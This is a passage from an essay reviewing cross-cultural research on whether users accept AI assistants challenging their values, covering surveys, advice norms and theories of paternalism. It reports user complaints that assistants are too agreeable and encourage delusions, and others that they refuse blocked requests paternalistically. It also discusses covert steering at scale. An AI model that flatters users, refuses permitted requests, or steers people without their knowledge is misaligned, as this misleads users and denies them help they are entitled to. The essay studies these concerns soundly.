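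These differences are weak evidence about culture. The researchers made no predictions and tested many combinations of values and groups, so some differences probably arose by chance. They also note that the sample covers only one African country. And people writing a few sentences tend to mention whatever is on their minds. Only one of the 1,500 mentioned honouring elders, but that is a poor measure of how much people respect their parents.

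### Where autonomy ranks

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made people choose between sets of ethical principles, whereas an open question lets people ask for everything they like. They asked 829 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and China to imagine using an AI system for medical treatment, a bank loan or education. Each person then made 11 choices between two systems, each offering four of eleven principles.

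The researchers used the choices to estimate a weight for each principle. The value *V* of a system is the sum of the weights of its principles, and the probability that someone chooses system A over system B is:

*P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))*

Privacy had the highest overall weight, at 0.226, while solidarity was the baseline, at 0. If the only difference between two systems is that A offers privacy and B offers solidarity, the model predicts that 56% of people will choose A. If A instead offers freedom and autonomy, which has a weight of 0.049, the prediction is only 51%. Most people in the experiment therefore gave autonomy little priority over the least valued principles.

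The order of the principles varied between countries:

| Country | Highest weights | Rank of freedom and autonomy out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Trust, privacy, fairness | 6th |
| Germany | Privacy, fairness, avoiding harm | 9th |
| Australia | Privacy, avoiding harm, transparency | 9th |
| China | Transparency, fairness, privacy | 11th |

These ranks come from adding each country's reported difference to the overall weights. The published weights for China don't match that calculation, apparently because Carroll and colleagues added the Chinese differences to the German weights by mistake. Freedom and autonomy come last in China with either set of weights.

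The experiment gives little support for the idea that Chinese users would mind pushback less. Participants saw "freedom and autonomy" described as respecting free expression, asking for users' consent and protecting them from manipulation. An assistant could do all three and still tell a user that they are wrong. The Chinese version also translated "autonomy" as *zizhi* (自治), which usually refers to the self-government of regions or organisations. A word closer to personal choice, such as *zizhu* (自主), might have appealed to more people. The researchers had a second translator put the text back into English as a check, but both words can be translated as "autonomy".

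Low weights can also result from careless or random choices, because someone who chooses almost at random will appear to care little about any principle. The Chinese weights were lower than average for nine of the eleven principles, and the Chinese participants came from a different online panel than the others. They may have had weaker preferences, found the task harder or paid less attention. Comparing the order of principles within each country reduces this problem, but China's weights are so close together that their order is uncertain too.

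In the same experiment, preferences varied widely within countries. The largest group, 47% of all participants, showed no clear preference for any principle except making developers responsible for malfunctions. Chinese participants were more likely than others to belong to this group and Australians less likely, but a policy based on either country's average preferences would suit many people there badly.

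### Local views, within limits

People who want an assistant to reflect local values may regard pushback based on foreign values as out of place. Stanford University and Meta tested this idea in a deliberative poll, in which people answer a survey, read background material, discuss it in small groups, question experts, then answer the survey again. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States who took part in October 2023. The table shows the percentage who supported each proposal before and after the discussions.

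| An AI chatbot should... | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw on views from the user's national organisations, whatever their human rights record | 53.5 → 43.7 | 28.3 → 30.0 | 34.5 → 34.4 | 35.3 → 38.7 |
| Draw on those views unless they conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups | 53.4 → 61.3 | 57.5 → 70.4 | 59.5 → 68.1 | 51.4 → 62.4 |
| Draw on views from international organisations, even if they conflict with local ones | 70.0 → 62.4 | 64.5 → 62.7 | 47.1 → 55.1 | 52.0 → 54.8 |
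| Draw on views from the country where it was created | 72.4 → 77.4 | 41.4 → 51.4 | 38.7 → 47.9 | 44.6 → 57.7 |
| Cite local media and national guidance, even against its maker's values | 66.6 → 62.3 | 67.5 → 71.2 | 68.8 → 75.2 | 58.3 → 64.0 |

In all four countries, most people supported using national views as long as those views respect human rights. After the discussions, less than half in each country supported using national views without that condition. An assistant that challenges users' values on human rights grounds might therefore have more public support than one that simply expresses its maker's opinions.

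The agreement may be limited, because people can disagree about what human rights require. For example, one parent could support the condition because it protects a gay son from being shamed, and the other because it protects a family's freedom to teach its religion. They would want opposite things from an assistant advising the family.

People also supported proposals that can conflict. After the discussions, majorities in Brazil, Germany and the United States wanted chatbots to draw both on views from the user's country and on views from the country where the chatbot was made. For a Brazilian using an American chatbot, those views may differ. Participants rated each proposal separately, so the poll doesn't show which they would choose when the two conflict.

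The discussions changed some answers considerably. Before them, Brazilians were almost as likely to support using national views without the human rights condition as with it. Afterwards, support was 18 points higher with the condition than without it. A survey that records only first reactions could therefore understate how much people in a country would care about human rights after some thought.

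After the poll's discussions, only 33% to 41% of people in each country thought that a chatbot designed as an assistant should be able to reply in ways, or on topics, that some people might find offensive. This question is only loosely related to pushback, because a crude joke or an accurate answer about religion can offend someone as well as a moral challenge can. A question about emotional cues is more closely related to reframing. Between 61% and 76% of people supported letting a chatbot use such cues to direct the conversation and give support, provided that the user knows. That suggests people may accept some steering if it is open and meant to help.

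Chang and colleagues treat the results as representative of each country, but only about 9% of the 16,344 people first interviewed took part. The researchers adjusted for age, gender and education, but not for willingness to spend a weekend discussing AI. People who enjoy discussion may be more open to having their views questioned.

Later forums included countries that would be more useful for comparing attitudes to pushback. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* covers 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. It mainly asked how personalised and proactive AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, should be. Participants broadly supported personalised AI within limits, and according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, they wanted control over their interactions with agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide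 Forum on AI Agents* asked 503 people in India and the United States how agents should be used and where they would be most valuable. Both forums mainly asked what agents should do for people, and wanting control over an agent that books a flight doesn't necessarily mean wanting an assistant to keep quiet about a marriage.

### Surer of their beliefs, and wanting more criticism

Surveys have also asked how using AI has already affected people's beliefs. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* summarises seven rounds of surveys with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries during 2025. After using AI, 44.5% of people felt more certain of their beliefs and 4.8% felt less certain. People were about three times as likely to say that social media had made them doubt their beliefs as to say that AI had.

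This could mean that assistants flatter people, but there are other explanations. Someone who checks a fact and turns out to be right has good reason to feel surer. And if people everywhere react as they did in the Michigan experiment, where only agreement significantly changed confidence, many will become surer and few less sure even if assistants disagree with them fairly often. The survey combines all kinds of beliefs, so it can't show whether the effect is as strong for values as for facts.

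The same surveys found that 55% of people trust AI chatbots, but only about 34% trust the companies that make them. People might therefore take an objection more seriously if it seems to come from the assistant's own judgement than from company policy. Companies would then have a reason to hide where an objection comes from, which would be hard to reconcile with being open about pushback.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* gives a better idea of what individual users object to. In the 80,508 interviews mentioned earlier, held in December 2025, a version of Claude asked users what they hoped for from AI and how its development might go against their values. Another Claude-based system then sorted the answers into categories, and one person could raise several concerns.

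In 11.7% of interviews, people worried that AI is too restricted, and in 10.8%, that it is too agreeable. The first group complained of paternalism, excessive safety measures and blocked requests. The second worried that AI encourages delusions instead of pushing back. One American said that Claude had reinforced a mistaken view of their family and "should have been more critical of me". Interviewees were not asked directly about flattery, so more of them would probably object to it if asked.

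One person could reasonably make both of these complaints. They might want the assistant to say that their plan for their sister is selfish and then help them write the letter anyway. The PRISM respondents who rejected guardrails but wanted painful truths seem to have had similar preferences. A single scale from "wants less pushback" to "wants more" would misrepresent them, because they want more disagreement and fewer refusals.

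In other interviews, people in Brazil and India valued being able to learn from AI without feeling judged, and an assistant that moralised could take that away. But a South Korean user described confiding in Claude while a friendship was under strain, and later regretting not having talked to the friend instead. Gently suggesting a call to the friend might have helped this user more than just listening.

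About 22% of people worried about losing human autonomy, which included being forced to use AI and having it make decisions without oversight. A Japanese student said that Claude seemed to be "drawing the line" and that even the opinion they had just expressed didn't feel like their own. An assistant can have this kind of influence without openly disagreeing, so a rule that only limits how often it objects would not prevent this influence.

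The regional differences Anthropic highlights are mostly about matters other than flattery. North Americans worried more than average about how governments regulate AI, Western Europeans about privacy, and East Asians about losing the ability to think for themselves. Fewer complaints about flattery in a region wouldn't show that people there like it more. In sub-Saharan Africa, 18% of people had no concerns about AI, compared with 8% in North America, so almost any particular complaint is likely to be rarer there.

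### From stated preferences to acceptance

What people say they want is better evidence of descriptive legitimacy than of acceptance. Someone who writes that an AI should "leave the decision to the human" is saying what they think it is entitled to do. They might still find a particular objection from an AI useful and forget that they ever opposed such objections.

PRISM contains a few examples of this gap. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read 50 of its conversations and found two in which the user preferred the reply with the most factual errors, even though truthfulness was the most popular request in the survey. In another conversation, a user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. This user may sincerely want the truth from an AI but feel sure they already know it. Similarly, many people who say they want to be challenged may be imagining challenges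 to beliefs they hold loosely.

The participants who wanted the manager's stereotype challenged were judging a reply to an imaginary stranger. Most people probably find it easier to support correcting someone else than being corrected themselves. A survey could measure the two separately by asking half of its participants how an assistant should answer a stranger who wants to keep a sister at home, and the other half how it should answer them if they made the same request. If the gap between the two answers varied by country, surveys about strangers would be a misleading guide to where people accept being challenged themselves.

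Asking people to choose between actual replies brings researchers closer to behaviour, but the choices may not show which values people want an assistant to express. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examines PRISM conversations about values and controversial topics, measuring how far the values in the chosen reply differed from those in the rejected one. Even when the two replies expressed very different values, people mostly chose for general quality, such as helpfulness, accuracy or style. Some may even have chosen the reply that fitted their own values less well. So if users in one country rate replies containing pushback highly, they may have liked other things about those replies.

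## Who may correct whom in different societies

Researchers know much more about how people in different countries correct each other than about how they respond to correction from an AI assistant. Findings about people are only indirect evidence of how users respond when an assistant challenges their values, because the findings apply only if users treat an assistant somewhat like another person.

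### Responses to bad behaviour in 57 countries

*Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 22,863 people in Australia and 7 African, 10 American, 18 Asian and 21 European countries. Participants judged ten scenarios. One was an animation in which a figure used up a shared resource. Four described behaviour unsuited to its setting: listening to music on headphones at a funeral, sleeping in a restaurant, singing in a library and reading a newspaper at the cinema. The other five described possible overreactions to bad behaviour, such as a man becoming physically aggressive towards someone who had insulted his mother.

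For each scenario, participants rated how appropriate the behaviour was, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 5 (extremely appropriate). They then rated four responses to it on the same scale: making an angry remark to the person responsible, talking about them to someone else, avoiding them in future, and doing nothing.

To cancel out habits of marking high or low, the researchers shifted each person's 50 ratings to give everyone the same average. They also allowed for how bad people thought each violation was:

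*rating = country's level + b₁ × (country's average view of the violation) + b₂ × (this person's view of it) + individual differences and chance*

The study compared the countries' adjusted levels. Without the adjustment, a country where people particularly dislike singing in libraries would look like one where people particularly like correcting others.

Almost everywhere, the worse people thought a behaviour was, the more appropriate they found it to respond. Across the ten scenarios, ratings of the behaviour had an average correlation of −0.77 with ratings of an angry remark, −0.67 with gossip, −0.39 with avoiding the person and +0.57 with doing nothing.

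If this carries over to assistants, users may be reluctant to accept challenges to their values. Someone who sings in a library may know that they shouldn't, but a user who wants their sister to stay near their parents probably thinks the wish is right. The user would then see nothing to correct, so an objection may seem out of place to them in any country. An onlooker who finds the wish selfish would be more likely to approve of the objection.

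People rated an angry remark highest in 26 countries and doing nothing highest in the other 31. In 17 of those 31, they rated gossip above any other way of showing disapproval. The table shows the average rating of each response and how countries' ratings correlate with three other measures. Power distance, another of Hofstede's dimensions, is how far people in a country accept unequal power.

| Response | Average rating | Correlation with individualism | Correlation with power distance | Correlation with median income |
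|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2.67 | +0.48 | −0.51 | +0.45 |
| Angry remark | 2.61 | −0.37 | +0.34 | −0.36 |
| Gossip | 2.40 | +0.43 | −0.43 | +0.58 |
| Avoiding the person | 2.02 | −0.37 | +0.36 | −0.37 |
| Physical confrontation | 1.80 | −0.61 | +0.69 | −0.67 |

The figures for physical confrontation come from two of the overreaction scenarios, so its average isn't strictly comparable with the others.

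Gossip was more acceptable in societies where other ways of showing disapproval were less acceptable. Its acceptability correlated at −0.72 with that of physical confrontation, −0.57 with avoiding the person and −0.50 with an angry remark. Adjusting everyone's ratings to the same average somewhat exaggerates these correlations, because a person who rates one response higher must then rate others lower. But the pattern remained when the researchers instead compared each response with doing nothing.

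In these results, angry remarks were, if anything, more acceptable in less individualist countries, which doesn't fit the idea that people in collectivist societies avoid confrontation to keep the peace. In *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions*, a study of 398 people in Britain, Spain and China, Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues (2023) also found that the Chinese participants regarded uncivil people as more immoral than the British did, and exerted more social control over them.

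However, the link with individualism is weak. A correlation of −0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation between countries, and the individualism scores are based on old data. Wealthy countries can also have strict norms. According to Science Norway, Norway's norms were about as strict in the survey as those of Pakistan, India and South Korea.

Eriksson and colleagues used convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to recruit. They aimed for about 200 students in one major city per country, and added non-students in 31 countries. Students and non-students in the same country gave similar answers, as did people in different cities, but the survey can't show what villagers or people far from a university think. The answers may also become outdated. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, which covers 25,422 people in 90 societies, reports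 that people now tolerate more kinds of everyday behaviour.

### The routes an assistant lacks

A cousin who disapproves of the user's plan for their sister could mention it to an aunt, who might raise it gently with the user a few weeks later. The cousin could also avoid the user for a while. An assistant normally can't do either. It can address the user directly, decline to help, or help and say nothing.

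Where people prefer gossip to a direct remark, an assistant that objects has to do so in a way they consider less appropriate. By this reasoning, users in richer and more individualist countries should find pushback harder to accept. That is an inference from ratings of human behaviour, and nobody has tested it with assistants.

There are several reasons to doubt it. Participants rated an *angry* remark, and assistants seldom sound angry. This may matter because *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures*, which analyses the same survey, connects approval of sanctions with those emotions, especially in societies that value individual autonomy. Participants were also onlookers, judging behaviour that mostly took place in public. Someone can approve of scolding a noisy stranger in a library and still hate being scolded about their own family. An assistant can also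 challenge a user fairly indirectly, by reframing the issue. Asking "What does your sister hope to get from this job?" raises her interests without accusing anyone.

A society's approval of gossip could also make pushback less welcome, even if its people don't mind plain speaking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that gossip lets people find out whether others share their view of someone's behaviour. A user who complains to an assistant about their sister is doing much the same thing. If the assistant defends the sister, the user may feel let down, as people do when a friend takes the other side.

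### Advice nobody asked for

Unsolicited advice that a Russian would offer as a kindness may seem intrusive to an American. The psychologists Yulia Chentsova-Dutton and Alexandra Vaughn reported in 2012 that Russians gave advice more often than Americans and saw it as part of supporting someone.

Chentsova-Dutton and Erina MacGeorge also planned a wider comparison, described in the grants database Grantome. They expected advice to harm relationships most where people prize independence and competence, as in North America and Western Europe, or face and harmony, as in East Asia. They expected Russians and African Americans, who put more weight on solving practical problems together, to respond to it better. These are hypotheses, not results, but they show why a single scale from individualist to collectivist may not predict much, since European Americans would resemble Chinese people more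 than African Americans in how they respond to advice.

People who rarely ask for advice don't necessarily dislike receiving it. Tavakoli (2013) describes a comparison in which Canadians asked for less advice than Iranians and felt more pressure from advice they hadn't requested. *Interpreting a Helping Hand* starts from nearly the opposite theory about Asian Americans, that asking for support may strain a relationship while receiving it unasked may strengthen the sense of belonging. Under this theory, European Americans should care less about whether they asked for the support.

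That theory depends on a relationship. An aunt who offers help unprompted has noticed that something is wrong, which is part of why her help is welcome. An assistant comments because the user has just typed a message. The user may still find it attentive, but has less reason to take its remark as a sign that they belong.

It is also unclear whether pushback counts as unrequested advice. A user who asks "Am I being unfair to her?" has invited an opinion. But if a user asks only for help writing a persuasive letter, an assistant that adds its view of the sister's rights is giving advice the user didn't request. If Canadians and Iranians react to assistants as they do to people, they should differ more over unrequested advice than over an answer to a direct question. A study that mixes the two kinds of request could miss the difference.

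### Directness, face and rank

Correction can also threaten a person's face, meaning the image of themselves that they want others to accept. In their 1987 book on politeness, the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson proposed that the threat has three sources:

*threat to face = social distance + listener's power over the speaker + how much the act itself imposes*

In Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness, the risk of offending someone is the sum of three things: the social distance between speaker and hearer, the hearer's power over the speaker, and how serious their culture considers the imposition. The greater the sum, the more a polite speaker will soften the remark or leave it out. A grandmother who tells the user to let their sister go risks little, because she is close to the user and senior to them. A junior colleague who says the same thing to a manager risks much more.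 Brown and Levinson expected societies to differ in how they judge each part of the sum.

An assistant's social distance from a user and its relative power are hard to rate. It is a stranger, but some people tell it things they wouldn't tell their friends. The user has nearly all the power because they can close the window at any time, but the assistant may know far more about subjects such as the law on parental care. The conversation is usually private, so there is no audience, which is what makes many corrections humiliating. This may be why some of the Brazilian and Indian users whom Anthropic interviewed valued learning from an AI without feeling judged.

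Closeness affects advice differently even within East Asia. *A Comparative Analysis of "Action-Directing" and "Reason-Giving" in Advice* (Song, 2025) found that Chinese speakers often advise people directly, even people they don't know well. Japanese speakers tend to avoid telling others what to do, and in less close relationships they also limit the reasons they give. Suppose an assistant tells users in both countries, "You should let her go, because she may resent you otherwise." If users see the assistant as a slight acquaintance, this advice breaks both conventions in Japanese but neither in Chinese.

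Indians and Chinese people also differ in how they advise a friend with a dilemma, although both score as more collectivist than Americans. Indians tend to prefer giving clear instructions, Chinese people tend to explain what to do in different circumstances, and Americans tend to reassure the friend and leave the decision to them. Goyal and Savani warn in *What to Consider Before Giving Advice on a Global Team* (2026) that American, Chinese and Indian employees can read the same guidance very differently and lose trust as a result. "It's your decision, and I'm sure you'll choose well" may therefore sound respectful to an American user and unhelpful to an Indian one.

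Other preferences are more widely shared. In *When Should Advice Be Given?*, 572 Americans and 540 people in mainland China read about a friend who gave them advice. Both groups thought the advice was better, and were more likely to follow it, when the friend first offered emotional support and asked about the problem. This fits the American experiments in which people preferred a chatbot that acknowledged their views and asked questions. It suggests that in both countries an assistant should find out why the user is worried about their parents before it objects.

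There is less evidence on rank. In the 57-country survey, people in countries with high power distance found angry remarks somewhat more acceptable than people elsewhere did, and found doing nothing less acceptable. Eriksson and colleagues had expected people there to accept confrontation more readily, since punishing someone asserts power over them. But the scenarios didn't vary the rank of the person responding, so the survey doesn't show that people in these countries accept correction from superiors in particular. They might accept an elder's rebuke and be outraged by the same words from a younger person. If so, whether they accept correction from an AI assistant would depend on which of the two it resembles.

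Comparisons between countries can also mislead when a problem is harder for one group than for another. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* criticises earlier experiments for this and introduces a task designed to avoid it. On that task, Germans and Chinese people showed the same basic patterns in taking advice, with some differences. The dilemma about the sister's job could distort a study of pushback in the same way. If most people in one country find it easy and most people in another find it agonising, they will respond differently to an assistant's view even if they feel the same about being corrected.

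### Whether both sides can be right

How people react to a moral objection may also depend on whether they think the disagreement has one right answer, a view philosophers call moral objectivism. Moral relativists think the right answer can differ between cultures or individuals.

Beebe, Qiaoan and colleagues (2015), in *Moral Objectivism in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, found very similar patterns among Chinese, Polish and Ecuadorian participants. In all three groups, whether people saw a moral statement as objective fact depended on how strongly they felt about the issue, how far their society agreed on it, and their age. If that holds more widely, the topic should affect how users see a moral statement more than their country does. A user may see a remark about cruelty as true or false, but a remark about whether grown children should live near their parents as one opinion among several.

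People's views of a moral disagreement also seem to depend on who is disagreeing. *Folk Moral Relativism* (Sarkissian, Park and colleagues) reports six studies in which people gave objectivist answers about two individuals from their own culture, but more relativist answers as the individuals came from increasingly different cultures or ways of life. Sousa, Allard and colleagues dispute this in *Folk Moral Objectivism* (2021). They think the result may be explained by assumptions participants made about the individual from the unfamiliar culture, and that people remain objectivists about harm they perceive as unjust.

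Both theories are hard to apply to an AI assistant, because a user in Lagos might see it as American, as belonging to no culture, or as a summary of what everyone has written. A user who sees it as American could listen to its argument for the sister's freedom without taking offence, but dismiss it as how Americans think. If many users reacted this way, a survey would show high acceptance of pushback even though it hadn't led them to reconsider their views.

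The measurements are disputed too. In many studies, participants are asked whether one of two people who disagree must be mistaken. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* points out that a cultural relativist should also say yes when both people belong to the same culture, because only one view can be dominant there. Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra (2022), in *Moral progress, knowledge and error*, avoided this problem by asking 409 people, nearly all of them American, whether moral progress, knowledge and error are possible in an objective sense, only relative to a culture or person, or not at all. The objective answer was chosen by 45% to 48% for morality in general and 28% to 34% for particular moral questions, such as abortion, compared with 78% to 84% for science in general. However, only 46% chose the objective answer about error for scientific statements such as the chemical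 formula for water, so some participants probably misunderstood the question. After reviewing conflicting results like these, Beebe (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism*, argues that ordinary people lean towards a form of relativism.

Even clear evidence about whether people are moral objectivists or relativists would not show how well they accept pushback from an AI assistant. Objectivists have a reason to listen, since they could be mistaken, but also a reason to be annoyed if they conclude that the assistant is wrong. Relativists may be relaxed about the objection and see no need to think about it.

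How the assistant talks about morality may have a more predictable effect. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025) reports that people see those who talk like relativists as more tolerant and empathic, and those who talk like objectivists as more serious about morality. Users might therefore accept "Families see this differently" more readily than "It's wrong to pressure her", but the assistant might also seem not to care much.

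### Tool, acquaintance or authority

This applies to assistants only if people hold them to the same rules. In the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued from experiments that people treat computers as social actors without realising it. Later work suggests that this varies with the person, the task and the system's design.

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Robin Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested how much people's tendency to see AI as humanlike varies between countries. In their first experiment, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 68% called the chatbot at least somewhat humanlike, 90% at least somewhat intelligent and 75% at least somewhat conscious.

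The countries fell into two groups on a five-point scale from machine-like to humanlike. The average was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Part of this gap may come from how people use rating scales. The Japanese and South Koreans answered more like the Americans and Germans, so any real difference is not between East and West.

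A chatbot can also seem human to people without having the standing to correct them. When the researchers asked in open questions what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% of people mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% mentioned how well it understood their perspective, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned morality.

The second experiment varied the chatbot's design for 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Some people got a chatbot with a human name, emojis and varying response times, some got a warm one that asked them about themselves, some got one with all of these features, and some got one with none. People wrote more messages to the most humanlike version than to the plainest one, but they didn't rate it as more competent, and they entrusted it with the same number of points in a game with real rewards.

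The researchers conclude that humanlike design made the chatbot seem more human in every country, but the effect of the most humanlike version was statistically significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects elsewhere. The chatbot also never disagreed with anyone, so the experiment shows only that a friendlier manner doesn't automatically make people trust an assistant more.

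These experiments did not include China because OpenAI's model wasn't available there. *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (2026) cites an analysis of nearly a million posts on Twitter and the Chinese platform Weibo, which found that Chinese users approached AI more socially and with more emotional expression, while Americans focused more on tasks. People who post about AI are not typical users, and the two platforms also differ in ways other than culture.

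Comment Robert, a chatbot on Weibo, is a rare example of a machine that comments without being asked. It replies to people's posts at random, sometimes kindly and sometimes harshly. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,946 exchanges that users had sent to an online community called the Robert Victims Alliance. The remarks could seem warm and funny, but some hid hostility behind polite or neutral wording. Users wrote about feelings such as disappointment and frustration, which suggests that they took the remarks as social behaviour and not as a software fault. But people probably sent in only the most striking exchanges. Robert also comments in public, where face is at stake, so an objection in a private chat may hurt less.

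There is less evidence that people see assistants as authorities. Most people rate a chatbot as intelligent, but expertise in one subject, such as arithmetic, doesn't create a right to comment on another, such as someone's family.

### Predictions that would tell these views apart

The three views lead to different expectations about the user who asks for help in persuading their sister to stay.

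| If users see the assistant as... | What should bother them about pushback | How countries should differ |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | Not getting the letter they asked for | Little, and not in line with how people correct each other |
| An acquaintance | Bluntness, unrequested opinions and loss of face | As with people: Russians should mind unrequested objections less than Americans, and Japanese users should mind direct instructions more than Chinese ones |
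| An authority | Correction on matters outside its competence or role | More acceptance where people defer to elders, teachers or officials |

An experiment could test whether users see the assistant as a tool, rather than as an acquaintance or an authority. For some users, the assistant would write the whole letter and then add its objection. For others, it would object without writing the letter. If users see a tool, most of their irritation should disappear once they have the letter. If they see an acquaintance or an authority, the objection and its wording should matter to them even then.

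To distinguish an acquaintance from an authority, researchers could show people in many countries the same objection from an assistant, from someone of their own age and from a respected elder, and ask how acceptable each one is. Then, for each participant:

*A = a + b·P + c·S*

Here, *A* is the person's acceptance of the objection from the assistant, *P* from a peer and *S* from a senior, and *a* is a starting level. A large *b* would mean that people judge an assistant as they judge a peer, and a large *c* would mean that they judge it as they judge a senior. If both are near zero, findings about correction by other people are a poor guide to correction by assistants. People who take correction well from peers probably also take it well from seniors, so it would be hard to separate *b* from *c* using averages from ten countries. Answers from several hundred individuals in each country would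 make this easier.

Researchers could also change one social detail at a time. If users worry about losing face, they should find pushback harder to accept when a relative can read the conversation. If they respond to authority, they should accept it more readily when told that a council of doctors or religious scholars has approved the assistant's advice. Asking permission first ("May I say how this might look to her?") should help most where people dislike unrequested advice, and should only waste the time of users who see the assistant as a tool.

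A user's view of an AI assistant may change within a single conversation. In the University of Michigan experiment, Americans saw an AI as more machine-like after it challenged them. A user could treat an assistant as a confidant while it agrees, then decide it is only a program once it sides with the user's sister. Researchers would therefore need to ask people how they see the assistant both before and after it objects.

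## How societies differ on paternalism and personal choice

When an assistant questions a user's plans, the user may call it paternalistic. Philosophers use the word more narrowly, and most challenges to a user's values don't qualify. Societies differ in how far they let others steer a person's choices for that person's own good, but nearly all the evidence concerns governments, doctors and relatives rather than AI assistants.

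### What counts as paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to other people. He thought the adult's own good could not justify force but was a good reason for "reasoning with him, or persuading him, or entreating him". By this standard, an assistant may tell a user that their plan is a mistake.

Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* (1972) starts from Mill's principle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Dworkin proposes that someone acts paternalistically towards another person when three conditions hold:

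- Interference: the act, or the failure to act, limits the person's liberty or autonomy.
- No consent: the person has not agreed to it.
- Motive: the only reason for it is to promote the person's own welfare, interests or values.

The borrower who asked for loan rates in order to invest $50,000 in cryptocurrency makes a useful test.

| What the assistant does | Interference? | No consent? | Only for the borrower's good? |
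|---|---|---|---|
| Argues against the loan once, then gives the rates | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Keeps repeating the argument after the borrower asks it to stop | A little, growing with each repetition | Yes | Yes |
| Refuses to give the rates | Only if the borrower depends on the assistant or has a claim to its help | Yes | Yes, unless the company is protecting itself |

An assistant that argues against a loan usually isn't interfering with the borrower's choice, even if the borrower never asked for an opinion, because it offers a reason and leaves the loan available. It does interfere if it lies about the risk or hides information the borrower has a right to, both of which Dworkin lists among the clear cases of interference.

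Nagging is harder to classify. Mill allowed pleading, so persistence alone doesn't make an argument paternalistic. But a borrower who has to read the same warning ten times to get loan rates loses time and gets irritated.

Refusing to help someone often doesn't interfere with their liberty, even though it appears to. Dworkin describes a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money and leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. The child had no legal claim to the money, so the father doesn't seem to have limited the child's liberty. Similarly, an assistant that won't look up loan rates doesn't limit the choices of someone who can find them in a minute, but it does limit those of a blind user who relies on it to read websites.

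The motive condition explains why protecting somebody else isn't paternalism. If an assistant refuses, because it would wrong the sister, to help a user pressure her into giving up a job, it is acting for her sake. The user can still call the assistant biased or meddling, but it isn't treating the user as unable to look after themselves. However, if the sister knows what she would lose and has asked her family to talk her into giving up the job, an assistant that refuses to help, in order to protect her, is overriding her wishes. Dworkin calls this "impure" paternalism and gives the example of a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers who accept the risk.

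Even real paternalism may be justified. Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism, and Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines the soft form as the view that interference can be justified only when the person's choice wasn't substantially voluntary. In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him go if he does. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even if he knows. An assistant that asks the borrower "Do you know you could lose the money and still owe it?" and then gives the rates is acting consistently with soft paternalism. Only hard paternalism could justify refusing after the borrower has said yes.

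Weak paternalists would interfere only with mistakes about how to reach a goal, while strong paternalists would also interfere with the goal itself. Challenging a user's values means challenging their goals, so a weak paternalist could defend an assistant that argues about those goals but not one that obstructs them.

In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes judging people by standards within their own outlook from judging them by outside standards. An assistant that objects to a user's letter by saying "You want her to trust you, and this letter could damage that trust" appeals to something the user already cares about, while "Grown children don't owe their parents this" appeals to a standard the user may reject. Internal objections would adapt to different societies without a company having to decide what each society values. But Ben-Moshe's internal standards include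 those of a person's "true" or "ideal" self, and an assistant could easily mistake its own values for those of the user's ideal self.

### Steering without forbidding

Dworkin's conditions apply to one act at a time, which may be the wrong way to judge an assistant that many people use every day. If an assistant made the same mild case for personal freedom in 10 million conversations about family duty and changed the decision in one of every hundred, it would change 100,000 decisions without forbidding anything. Opinionated friends also influence people, but a person's friends often disagree with one another, while a single assistant may lean the same way with everyone.

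This kind of influence resembles what Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call a nudge, a change in how choices are presented that predictably alters what people choose without removing options or significantly changing their costs. For example, a cafeteria might put fruit at eye level. Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges partly by arguing that every way of arranging choices influences people, and an assistant likewise has to mention one option first.

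Most nudges wouldn't meet Dworkin's interference condition, but they can still be objectionable if they work without people's knowledge or exploit flaws in their thinking. The encyclopedia entry discusses a limited test: a nudge reduces someone's autonomy if, on learning of it, they would reject its influence and it would stop working. By this test, openly stating an objection is among the least worrying ways for an assistant to steer a user, because the user can see and answer it. Giving three reasons for the sister to leave and only one for her to stay, while appearing neutral, is more worrying. Being open about an influence may also do little to weaken it. In a study of end-of-life care that the entry describes, telling people about a default option did not reduce its effect.

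The argument from scale therefore implies that companies have a duty to justify the views their assistants favor, even if no single conversation is paternalistic. It doesn't show that assistants should stop objecting, because an assistant that always agrees also steers people by making them surer of what they already wanted.

### Support for nudges in different countries

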